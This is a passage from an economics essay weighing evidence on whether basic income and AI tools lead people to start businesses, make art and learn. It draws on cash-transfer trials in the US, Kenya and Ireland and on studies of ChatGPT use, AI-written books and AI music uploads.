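A few recipients could have opened a bakery or finished a novel without noticeably changing the average hours in these trials. To find such people, researchers have to count new businesses and finished works, or study people who are likely to produce them.

### Too little money or too much risk

Someone with a plan for a business may lack the money to start it, or may have the money but fear losing it. A lump sum helps more with the lack of money, while a lasting monthly payment helps more with the fear.

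The earlier example of a cautious worker, who took a gamble once a grant made the worst outcome less bad, left out start-up costs. Suppose a cook needs $15,000 for an oven and a deposit on a shop, and no bank will lend it to her. At $1,000 a month, she would have to save her entire UBI for fifteen months, and recipients in the OpenResearch trial saved almost none of theirs. If she received the trial's full $36,000 at once, she could open next month. But if the bakery failed after a year, she might have nothing left, whereas a lifelong monthly payment would keep coming.

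If lack of capital keeps most people from starting businesses, a lump sum should create more businesses than monthly payments of the same total value. If fear of failure is what stops them, monthly payments should do better, as long as people expect them to last.

### Ideas and businesses in the OpenResearch trial

The OpenResearch trial paid people monthly, so it tests whether protection against failure encourages people to start businesses better than it tests whether startup money does. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients became more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business. The effect on whether they started one was positive but very small, though the data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points.

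The shares below come from OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024), on entrepreneurship.

| Measure | Recipients | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Had an idea for a business, end of trial | 63% | 57% |
| Black participants with an idea, end of trial | 74% | 66% |
| Women who had ever started or helped start a business, year three | 36% | 31% |
| Black participants who had ever done so, year three | 43% | 34% |

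More than half of the low-income adults in the control group had an idea for a business. The grant made such ideas slightly more common and raised recipients' own estimate of their chance of starting a business within five years by 3 percent. Few of these plans became businesses during the trial.

The increases among women and Black recipients are larger but less reliable than the average for everyone. OpenResearch's *How Unconditional Cash Transfers Filled The Gap* calls the result for Black recipients exploratory, and researchers who compare many subgroups will find some differences by chance. The question also counted people who had helped with someone else's business, and its use of "ever" could include businesses started before the trial.

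Still, the results may reflect a real effect that took time to appear. About two-thirds of participants were women, so a five-point rise among them would raise the overall share by more than three points if the share among men stayed the same. Vivalt and colleagues found that the effect on business activity grew over time and narrowly missed statistical significance in the third year. A longer trial might find a small increase.

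Lack of capital probably explains some of the gap between ideas and businesses. Recipients with lower incomes showed more interest in starting a business, but those with higher incomes were more likely to buy materials for one. OpenResearch thinks the cash may have taken the place of bank loans for Black recipients, because Black business owners in the United States apply for loans more often than white owners and get them less often. One participant was applying for grants to pay for things like a cash register.

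Most of the new businesses were small. Some participants printed T-shirts, and one bought a vending machine for an apartment block. Ms. Magazine's *The Results of the Biggest Study on Guaranteed Income Programs* mentions online yoga classes and a recipient who took graphic design classes to start a digital art business. Some women said they chose to work for themselves because flexible hours made childcare easier. These businesses may be good for the people who run them, but they are very different from the products Altman imagined.

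### Payments to whole villages in Kenya

The best comparison of lump sums and monthly payments comes from rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in 195 villages. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, assigned the villages at random to different payments. In 44 villages, each adult gets $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for 12 years. In 80 others, each adult got the same amount for two years, and in 71, each got a lump sum of about $500. Another 100 villages got nothing. Two of the economists are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

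The main survey took place about two years after payments began, when all three groups had received about the same amount. Only the 12-year group still expected to receive much more. The table shows the effects, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. Chance could easily explain the changes marked "unclear".

| | Control villages | 12 years | Two years | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-farm businesses per village | 16.1 | +5.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
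| Their combined monthly net revenue | $26,400 | +$26,100 | +$10,500 (unclear) | +$31,000 |
| Household hours a year in own non-farm business | 523 | +96 | +91 | +82 (unclear) |
| Household hours a year in wage work | 1,032 | −100 | −69 (unclear) | −27 (unclear) |
| Household hours a year in all work | 2,752 | +62 (unclear) | +110 (unclear) | +79 (unclear) |

By these estimates, the long-term payments raised the number of non-farm businesses by about 35 percent, although the economists give 25 percent in their introduction. People did not work less overall. With the long-term payments, they moved from wage work, mostly on other people's farms, into their own businesses. This is the clearest evidence for the optimists' view on business, and the payments went to everyone in the village.

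But most people did not start a business. The average village had 118 adults, so the long-term payments led to about one extra business for every 21 adults, and the lump sum to one for every 18. Some of the extra businesses may belong to newcomers, because the villages that got lump sums gained about 13 percent more households.

### Why the form of payment mattered

The lump sum produced more than twice as many new non-farm businesses as two years of monthly payments with the same total value, which suggests that many people lacked the capital to start one. But a lack of start-up capital cannot explain why the 12-year group also started more businesses than the two-year group, when both had received the same monthly sums for the same time.

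Banerjee and colleagues explain the difference with a model of households that can't borrow and whose savings lose value, for example through inflation. Some can start a business that pays well but needs a large initial investment. In one simulation, a household has $1,432 in savings, the payments raise its monthly income from $210 to $341, and the business costs $2,900 to start. A household with a lump sum invests immediately. A household with 12 years of payments saves until it can afford the business, because it will still have money to invest in it for years afterwards. A household with two years of payments doesn't start it, because the payments would end soon after it had saved enough. If the business costs only $1,450, all three start it immediately.

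The villagers' savings support this explanation. Many joined rotating savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot, so that small payments become a lump sum. Households in the 12-year villages increased their yearly payments into these clubs by $192, compared with $22 in the two-year villages and $44 in the lump-sum villages. Tavneet Suri, one of the economists, told Michigan Public (2023) that this was how the 12-year group invested more. A permanent UBI could therefore provide capital as well as security, if people save it or can borrow against it.

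The long-term payments may also have reduced the fear of failure, though the trial did not isolate this. All three types of payment reduced depression, but the lump sum did so only about half as much as the 12-year payments. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had invested their lump sum worried because they had no further payments to fall back on.

### A Kenyan village and a rich country

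The results from these villages are hard to apply to the United States or Germany. Households in the control villages already spent more than 60 percent of their working hours on their own farms and businesses, so starting a small shop was a familiar step. In a rich country most people work for an employer, and $500 would cover only a small part of the cost of opening a shop.

The payments also brought in customers. The money amounted to about 11 percent of village spending, and the growth in business came almost entirely from shops, which sold goods made elsewhere to neighbours who had more to spend. This money came from foreign donors. A government that funded a UBI with taxes would remove about as much spending power from the country as it added, although it could still move some from richer areas to poorer ones.

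Poverty also helps to explain why people didn't choose more leisure. In the baseline survey, 85 percent of households reported going hungry at some point in the past year. People in that position have urgent uses for extra income, whereas an American with a secure income may prefer more time off.

Extra capital may also mainly help people start earlier. In Uganda, a programme gave groups of young people one-off grants worth about $375 a person to set up in a trade. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that recipients earned more and did more skilled work for up to four years, but that non-recipients had largely caught up by the ninth year. After 12 years, during the pandemic, men who had received grants were again ahead, earning 22 percent more. GiveDirectly has an interest in showing that cash works, but it reports the years when the gains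 faded.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's yearly dividend is better evidence about rich economies, but it is small. Feinberg and Kuehn (2020), in *Does a guaranteed basic income encourage entrepreneurship?*, compared the number of new small firms in Alaska and other states from 1977, before the dividend began, to 2014. The dividend seems to have increased the number of new firms, but the effect faded over time. Surveys of self-employment gave a similar result.

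The early rise could mean that the dividend helped people who had been waiting to start a business, leaving fewer of them afterward. It could also reflect the oil industry, since oil prices collapsed in 1986 and Alaska depends on oil more than other states do. A single person could not live on the dividend, but Feinberg and Kuehn note that it can replace much of a poverty-level income for a bigger family, enough to soften a business failure.

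Some of the new firms may have opened because customers had more money to spend. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu's study of Alaska, employment did better in industries that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, than in those that sell elsewhere. Alaska resembles the Kenyan villages in this respect.

### Insurance for French founders

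A French reform protected founders against failure without giving them new capital. Until 2001, unemployed people in France lost their unemployment benefits if they started a business, even if it soon failed. After the reform, they could keep a claim to the benefits for up to three years, and the state topped up a founder's income to the level of the benefit. For example, someone entitled to €1,000 a month would get €700 if their new business earned €300, and nothing if it earned €1,800. The payment helped only people who thought they might succeed but were afraid they would not.

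Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, compared industries by the share of new firms that are one-person businesses, which unemployed people often start. After the reform, the number of new firms grew by 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries with the highest share than in the quarter with the lowest.

The new firms were smaller at first, but they survived, hired and grew about as well as earlier ones, and their founders were as well educated. Security in France seems to have attracted capable people who had been reluctant to take the risk, rather than the people with weak ideas that critics of a UBI might expect.

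The whole economy gained much less than the number of new firms suggests, because employment at small existing firms in the affected industries fell by 2.6 percentage points. This cancelled out most of the jobs that the new firms created. The remaining benefit was that workers in the new firms each produced about €7,000 more a year than workers in the shrinking ones.

A UBI would have a similar effect on unemployed people who now lose benefits when they start a business. It would do less for someone with a job, who would still have to give up a salary. The French benefit also replaced about 62 percent of an average earner's take-home pay, while $12,000 a year would replace a much smaller share for most Americans. This may be one reason why the OpenResearch grant and American lottery wins led to only a few small businesses.

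### The pandemic surge in the United States

Between April 2020 and early 2021, the American government sent most adults up to $3,200 in three payments. The Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019, 4.4 million in 2020 and 5.4 million in 2021. Catherine Fazio, Jorge Guzman and two colleagues found that new business registrations rose soon after the government approved the payments, especially in Black neighbourhoods. This fits the OpenResearch results for Black recipients.

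But applications stayed at around five million a year after the payments stopped, so the cheques can't explain the whole rise. Many people had lost their jobs, shopping had moved online, and the government had also increased unemployment benefits. An application is only a request for a tax number, and the Bureau considers only about a third of applicants likely to hire anyone.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

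Ireland tested whether a secure income leads to more art by paying artists. From August 2022 to February 2026, its Basic Income for the Arts pilot gave 2,000 people €325 a week (Baker 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). That is about €16,900 a year, more than the OpenResearch trial paid and closer to a full UBI. The Irish Government reported that over 9,000 people applied and over 8,200 were eligible. The 2,000 were chosen by lottery, and about 1,000 others formed a control group and got a small payment for taking part.

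Smithsonian Magazine reports that artists in the pilot generally spent more time on their work and produced more art. The government's evaluation of the first year found that they spent about eight more hours a week on their art. A cost-benefit study by the consultancy Alma Economics, which the government published in 2025, found that recipients' monthly income from art rose by more than €500 on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280. They seem to have moved from jobs they did for money to work they wanted to do.

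The gain of eight hours a week is far larger than the gain in any productive activity in the OpenResearch trial, but the state paid about €40 for each extra hour. Recipients reported their hours in surveys rather than diaries, and they had a reason to report that the scheme was working because they knew the government would decide whether to continue it.

### What the €1.39 includes

The cost-benefit study estimated that society gained €1.39 for every euro the scheme cost, a figure that supporters often quote. Particle News describes it as a social return, which is different from a profit. *Second tranche of successful Basic Income for the Arts applicants notified* (Tabachnikoff, 2026) also reports that the scheme brought more economic benefit than it cost and improved artists' mental health.

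The consultants valued the benefits at just over €100 million, compared with a net cost of about €72 million. Almost €80 million of the benefits came from improvements in the artists' own wellbeing, or about €13,000 per recipient per year, and about €17 million came from the public's enjoyment of the arts. Without the wellbeing gains, the return would fall to about 30 cents for each euro.

Wellbeing is a real benefit, and it may be the best reason to pay artists or anyone else. But an extra €325 a week would probably make bus drivers happier too, so this part of the return is weak evidence of the art's value. It is also uncertain how long the gains would last, since recipients' greater wellbeing in the OpenResearch trial disappeared after the first year. However, the study may undervalue the art, because a book or song can become popular years after its release.

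### The 2026 scheme

Ireland has made the programme permanent, but each artist will be paid only temporarily. According to the Irish Government's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*, 2,000 artists will get €325 a week for three years, and the payments will taper off over three months at the end. Baker reports that a different 2,000 will then replace them. Casey (2026), in *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*, puts the cost of a full year at €34.4 million. An artist who expects to lose the payment in 2029 has good reason to keep a teaching job.

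More than 10,000 people applied, but by early December 2026 the government had selected only 1,247. It had rejected 150 appeals from people it considered ineligible and was still considering another 16. Some artists will wait until 2027 for their money, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). Unsuccessful applicants called the process "maddening" and complained that it lacked transparency. A participation income like Atkinson's would probably lead to similar disputes.

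### Paying people who already make art

The Irish results apply only to people who were already artists. The Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* limit the new scheme to professional artists who can show an active creative practice, and its question-and-answer document, *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026*, excludes "amateur or aspiring artists" and full-time students.

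Two quantities matter for a UBI. If s is the share of adults who are already artists, a is the extra time each of them spends on art, and b is the extra time everyone else spends, the average increase per adult is

s × a + (1 − s) × b

Artists in Ireland spent about eight more hours a week on their art when they received a basic income. The 8,200 eligible applicants in 2022 were roughly one Irish adult in 500, so if they all received a UBI and responded in the same way, they would add about one minute of art a week per Irish adult. If every other adult spent one extra minute a week on art, they would add about as much again. The surveys in the OpenResearch trial could not rule out an increase in hobbies of up to a quarter of an hour a week, so the rest of the population could add nothing or far more than the artists.

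Ireland therefore provides good evidence about the productive minority but almost none about most people. It suggests that committed artists lack time and will use money to get more of it. If the ten makers in the earlier example of 100 people responded like Irish artists, each would gain several times the 1.35 hours a week they gained there, and a larger share of a UBI's total effect on art would come from people who already make it.

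American programmes have the same limitation. Creatives Rebuild New York, funded by charitable foundations, paid 2,400 artists in New York State $1,000 a month for 18 months from 2022. More than 22,000 people applied. Applicants had to be artists with low incomes, so the programme reached poorer people than Ireland's did, and it paid them less, for half as long. It also gave 300 other artists salaried jobs with community organisations. Because both parts took only people who were already artists, neither could show how many others would take up art if they had a secure income.

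An older Dutch scheme provides better evidence on that question. From 1949 to 1987 the Netherlands paid visual artists who could not live from their work, in exchange for some of the art they made. The number of participants grew from a few hundred in the early 1960s to several thousand in the early 1980s, and public storage filled with works that few institutions wanted. Some people may have become artists because the income was available. But unemployment was also rising, art schools were producing more graduates, and many of the newcomers may already have been making art before they signed up.

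## What people do with AI tools and the time they save

AI tools offer a different test from a basic income. They save people time without paying them, and they make it much easier to write a book, record a song or build an app. If a lack of time or skill keeps most people from learning and creating, people who start using these tools should do more of both.

### Leisure browsing after ChatGPT

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied what Americans did on their home computers between 2021 and 2024. More than 200,000 households had let the measurement company Comscore record every website they visited and how long they stayed, in return for benefits such as free software. The economists used a language model to sort the 160,000 most visited sites by purpose. Leisure sites included social media, games and films. Productive sites included education,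 job hunting, search engines and shopping, a much broader category than learning or making things. Sites that people use for both, such as YouTube, went into a mixed group.

Comparing households that used ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who has just lost a job might start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also have more time for games, but ChatGPT would not have caused the extra gaming. The economists therefore needed an instrument, something that makes some households more likely to adopt ChatGPT but has no other effect on how their browsing changes.

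The economists calculated each household's exposure from its browsing in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Exposure was the share of browsing time spent on sites whose main activities a chatbot could mostly take over, such as Wikipedia, homework help and job listings. Because this measure used 2021 browsing, a job loss in 2024 could not have affected it. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of the most exposed third of households had tried ChatGPT, compared with 12 percent of the least exposed third. The economists compared households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area, and adjusted for the broad types of site the households visited.

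The estimate then comes from a division. When the logarithm of exposure was one unit higher, the share of households that had tried ChatGPT was about 0.019 higher, and the logarithm of leisure browsing time rose by about 0.029 more between 2022 and 2024. If exposure affected leisure only through ChatGPT, the few extra adopters must account for the whole rise:

0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

Leisure browsing rose by 150 log points. A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale, which is close to one percent for small changes but not for large ones. A rise of 150 log points means that leisure browsing was multiplied by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so a household that had spent 20 minutes a day on leisure sites would spend about 90. The share of browsing time that went to leisure rose by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, stayed about the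 same.

Blank and his co-authors conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and that people spent the time they saved on leisure. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80 percent of their browsing time went to productive sites and only 8 percent to leisure sites, so they were probably not using the chatbot mainly for fun. People who adopted ChatGPT spent a smaller share of their time on search engines and news, which a chatbot can replace, and a larger share on games.

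The economists also used rainfall to see how people divide extra time online, since bad weather keeps them indoors. When total browsing time rose by 10 percent, leisure browsing rose by about 14 percent and productive browsing by about 9 percent. Online entertainment is therefore a leisure luxury in this data too, taking up a larger share of browsing time as that time grows.

### How much the browsing records can show

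The 4.5-fold increase is hard to take literally. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT took up only 0.4 percent of all browsing time, and about one household in six had ever used it, so it accounted for roughly 2.5 percent of an adopter's browsing. It would be surprising if a tool used so little had more than quadrupled adopters' online leisure.

The margin of error is also very wide. Leisure browsing could have risen by anywhere from 11 percent to about 18-fold. Productive browsing could have fallen by almost two-thirds or nearly tripled, so "unchanged" is only the best guess. The rise in leisure's share is more certain, at between 16 and 45 percentage points.

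It is also unclear where the extra leisure time came from. Total browsing rose about 3.5-fold by the same method, and productive browsing did not fall, so the added hours must have come from activities the records don't cover. If people replaced television with online videos, their total leisure may not have changed. Blank and colleagues argue that people who spend so much more time online would normally do more productive browsing too, and that they didn't because ChatGPT made them more efficient. Their estimate of the efficiency gain, between 76 and 176 percent, depends on assumptions about how people value different activities.

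The records cover only home computers, so they leave out phones, where people do much of their scrolling, and offline activities such as painting. They might also leave out writing a novel in a word processor on the same computer.

The estimate also applies only to households that took up ChatGPT because of their earlier browsing habits, such as a family that did a lot of homework online. People who would have tried it anyway, or would never try it, might respond differently. Chatbots were far more capable by 2026 than in 2024, so a new study might find larger time savings. Even so, the best evidence on households suggests more leisure, with little sign that people used ChatGPT to free up time for study.

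### Time saved at work

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37 percent had done so in the previous week. These recent users reported that it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. That is slightly more than the reduction in work from the OpenResearch grant. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a small group saved more than 20 percent.

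The survey also asked users to rate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise exactly in step. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job. The share of work time that users spent on breaks or idle rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

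This supports their conclusion only in part. Half an hour is about a third of the time that users said they had saved. A correlation near zero also does not show that output stayed the same, because it would still be zero if every user produced 10 percent more, however much time they saved. It does show that the people who saved the most time did not generally use it to produce more. Those people were more satisfied with their jobs, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output.

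A randomised trial suggests why time saved with AI might stay at the office. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) compares office workers who were given an AI assistant for six months with colleagues who were not. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31 percent, but just as long in meetings. People can change how they answer email on their own, but they need others to agree to a shorter meeting. Most employees would also need permission to go home early. A worker with a spare half-hour at a desk can read the news on a phone but can't open a shop, so leisure at work is weak evidence of what people would do with a free day.

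American time diaries, by contrast, link exposure to AI with more work and less leisure. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks, and compared how people's hours changed between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. For people in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking, work rose by 3.75 hours a week more, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more, than for people in one a quarter of the way up.

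In a longer comparison, from 2004 to 2023, people in jobs more exposed to AI also worked longer hours. The leisure they lost was mostly time spent on activities such as socialising and relaxing, and their screen time hardly fell.

AI could lengthen the working week. Unlike a basic income, a tool that makes workers more productive can raise their hourly wage, so they lose more pay for each hour they take off. Jiang and colleagues found higher wages in occupations where AI mostly assists people rather than replacing them. They also suggest that AI helps employers monitor staff, and that workers with little bargaining power can't turn the productivity gains into shorter hours.

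The increase of 3.75 hours seems too large for AI alone to explain. Blank and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26 percent of employed Americans had used generative AI at work by late 2024. Even if the share of workers using AI in 2023 was 26 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the others, each user would have had to work more than 14 extra hours a week to produce the increase, assuming only users changed their hours. Many exposed jobs are desk jobs, so changes in remote work over the same two years may explain part of the increase. Jiang and colleagues also measured what AI could do in each occupation, not whether workers used it.

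The Korean and American results are compatible. A worker can finish each report faster, as the Korean workers said they did, and still work longer because the boss now wants more reports. In both cases, employers have a lot of influence over how workers use the time they save. They would not have that influence over someone who quit with a basic income.

### What people ask chatbots for

People's requests to chatbots show more directly what they want to do with AI. Blank and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report in which 69 percent of messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work.

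The most detailed public breakdown is a little older. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The table shows the categories closest to learning, creative work and business as shares of all messages, including work messages.

| What people asked for | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 10% |
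| How-to advice | 9% |
| Images and other media | 5% |
| Ideas for creative projects | 4% |
| Computer programming | 4% |
| Fiction | 1% |
| Games and role play | under 1% |

Tutoring and creative requests each made up about a tenth of messages. Most of the rest was everyday help, such as finding information or editing a text. No category covered starting a business, and someone planning one could have asked for programming, advice or help with a letter.

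In a report published in January 2026, Anthropic classified 46 percent of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, as work, 35 percent as personal and 19 percent as coursework.

These shares support the optimists much more than television viewing does, but they count messages and conversations, not hours. If a student asks ten quick study questions and then plays a game for three hours, the data would record only the learning. Many of the people asking for help with learning also have a course to pass. Blank and colleagues found that the sites Americans visited unusually often around the time they used ChatGPT included several that schools and colleges use to set homework. Studying for a course is different from taking up a subject by choice, which is what supporters of a UBI have in mind.

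### Whether people learn from it

Asking a chatbot about a subject does not guarantee that someone learns it. In an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics in class with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints rather than answers, or only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without a chatbot, but scored 17 percent lower in an exam without AI. Students with the hint-giving chatbot did far better than those without one on the practice problems and about as well in the exam.

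AI tutors can also help people learn faster. Greg Kestin and colleagues tested one in a Harvard physics course, instructing it to take students through problems step by step. In 2025 they reported that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in a well-run class, and in less time. The students were all enrolled in a demanding course, and the teachers had written the tutor's material.

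Adults who study alone are closer to the people a UBI might help. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those who could ask an AI assistant finished the task only slightly faster and averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who couldn't. People who used the assistant mostly to explain ideas did much better than those who let it write the code.

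AI therefore seems to help people who want to understand something and are willing to do the hard part themselves. This is an advance for someone with free time and no teacher. But most people who joined free online courses didn't finish them, and AI doesn't solve that problem.

### Books after language models

Books are a good test of whether people create more when AI makes it easier, because anyone can publish one on Amazon almost for free. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that the number of new English-language ebooks there held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022, then rose to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025.

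They also ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 randomly chosen books through software that detects AI writing. It flagged almost none of the books published before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The share it flagged passed 60 percent in 2025. Monthly releases rose from 100,000 to 300,000 at the peak, so if AI accounted for all of the growth, its share at the peak would be about 67 percent. Because the flagged share came close to that, AI seems to explain most of the growth.

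Few of the new books found many readers. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that a book with AI text collects about 61 percent fewer ratings in its first six years than a book without AI text from the same category and month. Most of the gap arises because less successful authors are more likely to use AI, and just over a third of it remains when comparing books by the same author. The gap also shrank between 2023 and 2025.

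They estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 0.4 percent in 2023 and about 7 percent in 2025. Under other assumptions about how easily readers swap one book for another, the 2025 estimate was between 3 and 10 percent. Tripling the number of books therefore made readers only slightly better off. In each category and month, the growth did not improve the 200 most popular new books, but it did improve those ranked below them. This fits the earlier example of doubling the number of songs.

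Some AI books do sell. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance and crime, and matched them to daily sales. Detection software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in 20 percent of the titles, and these books accounted for 12 percent of early sales. Their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in spring 2026. The most successful one took in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

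AI books may be reducing human writers' income. Among books with no AI text, revenue per book was lower for those launched in 2025 than for those launched in 2023 in seven of the eight genres, and it fell most where AI books were most common. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. If AI books did cause the fall, someone who used a UBI to write novels would find it harder to turn the writing into a business, although the UBI would also make the lost sales matter less.

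Reimers and Waldfogel report more reassuring results for human writing. They found that the number of books without AI text held steady, and that authors who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. Human writers could still earn less from each book, even if they publish as much as before.

### More writers or more books each?

Total output can rise because more people make things or because the same people make more. Supporters of a UBI hope that more people will create, so a rise in the number of makers would be much stronger evidence for their view than a rise in output from the same people.

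Both the number of people publishing books and the number of books each one publishes seem to have risen. In eight smaller book categories, Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in more than 40 percent of books by authors who first published after 2022, compared with about 10 percent of books by returning authors. This suggests that AI has brought in people who had not published before. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 385 authors who kept using AI after their first largely AI-written book, and 287 of them published more books a month than before. The most productive quarter wrote about 60 percent of the group's later AI books, a much milder participation inequality than among Wikipedia's editors.

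The count of new authors is probably too high, however, because researchers can see only the name on the cover. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year and sold about 50,000 copies. Researchers could count this one writer as 21 new authors. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a man who has put 445 AI-written books on sale on Amazon.

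An extra book also doesn't mean that someone spent many extra hours writing. Reimers and Waldfogel quote a service that promises a finished book in under 30 minutes. At half an hour each, the 200,000 extra books a month would take 100,000 hours to make, about as much time as 1,300 Americans spend watching television in a month. Many authors surely take far longer, but the number of books is no longer the rough guide it once was to how much time people spend writing.

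### Music and fake listeners

The gap between making and listening is even clearer in music. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that such tracks first made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. Yet they account for only 1 to 3 percent of listening.

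Even that figure may include fake plays. Streaming services pay by the play, so a fraudster can upload thousands of songs and use software to play them. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with collecting more than $10 million this way, using hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs. Deezer estimates that in 2025 up to 85 percent of the plays of AI tracks on its service were fraudulent. If that rate still holds and the 1 to 3 percent includes fake plays, real people's plays of AI tracks make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

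Fraud also makes the number of uploads a less reliable measure of creativity. Someone who generates 10,000 tracks for bots to play is not doing the creative work that supporters of UBI have in mind, but each track counts as a new song. Deezer does not publish how many people upload the tracks, so nobody outside the company can tell how many uploaders are hobbyists who have made their first song.

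The low share of listening doesn't prove that people dislike the music, because Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. It has excluded more than 42 million of them since it began detecting them. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 percent of those who stream music thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, while 57 percent of people do, according to Deezer's own data. Many people evidently can't tell which tracks are AI-generated. One AI track in a playlist is enough to put someone in the 57 percent, so that figure is consistent with very little listening to AI music overall.

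### Apps and new businesses

Software output took longer to grow. In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge plotted the number of new phone apps, computer games and websites, and saw no sign of the boom that AI coding tools were supposed to bring. The boom seems to have arrived soon afterwards. Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores, counted about 60 percent more new apps worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

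Like the count of books, this figure doesn't separate new developers from existing ones who release more. It also doesn't show how many of the apps have users, and it counts a business's app for its customers the same as a teenager's first game. But it leaves out software that people build only for themselves, such as a program to plan a family's meals. Such software may be a large share of what ordinary people make with AI.

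Business formation has responded less to AI tools so far. The Census Bureau counted about 5.5 million applications to start an American business in 2023 and 5.2 million in 2024, so the first two years of chatbots brought no surge. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, and a rise could have come later. A chatbot can write a business plan or a website in minutes, but it can't supply customers, the deposit on a shop or an income if the business fails. A UBI would help mostly with the last of these.

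## Whether low-effort leisure shows what people are capable of

Most of the evidence so far suggests that people who gain free time spend much of it on leisure. Supporters of a UBI can accept this and still argue that it shows little about what people could do.

What people do with their time depends on their abilities, what they want and the conditions they live in, but a time diary records only what they do. One person who watches television every evening may have no interest in music. Another may have played the cello for years, sold it to pay a bill, and now come home too tired to look for a replacement. Their diaries look the same, so watching television is evidence about people's conditions as well as their abilities. If many people are like the cellist, there is a lot of latent capacity, meaning ability to create or learn that people would use only under better conditions.

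Conditions clearly matter to some extent. In Notel, the Canadian town that got television late, people took part in fewer local activities once the signal arrived. How much conditions matter is harder to say, and seeing people watch screens today is weak evidence because we would expect it whether or not they could do much more. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that most people have a large untapped capacity to create and learn. The chance that people would mostly watch screens under today's conditions might be 90 percent if they have that capacity and close to 100 percent if they don't. Seeing them watch screens then lowers the 50 percent only to about 47 (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

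Suppose researchers remove something that supposedly holds people back, such as long working hours, and people still mostly watch screens. That result might have a 30 percent chance of occurring if people have a large latent capacity, and a 90 percent chance if they don't. Seeing it would lower the probability that they have a large latent capacity to about 23 percent. Studies that change people's conditions therefore test this argument much better than diaries of ordinary evenings.

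For latent capacity to support a UBI, the payment would also have to provide whatever is missing.

| Explanation for low-effort leisure | What people lack | Would a UBI provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Energy after work | Yes, for those who work less |
| Scattered time | Whole free days | Yes, for those who give up a shift or a job |
| Skills and exposure | Training, and people to learn from | Only indirectly |
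| Company and structure | Classes, partners and deadlines | Only indirectly |
| Design of entertainment | Relief from apps that hold their attention | No |
| Habit and norms | Years of practice, and others doing the same | Perhaps, if it is permanent and universal |

### Too tired to do anything else

Russell blamed fatigue for the passive pleasures of his day, and some research on working people supports him. In 2009, the psychologists Sabine Sonnentag and Anne Jelden reported that police officers spent less time on sport after more stressful working days.

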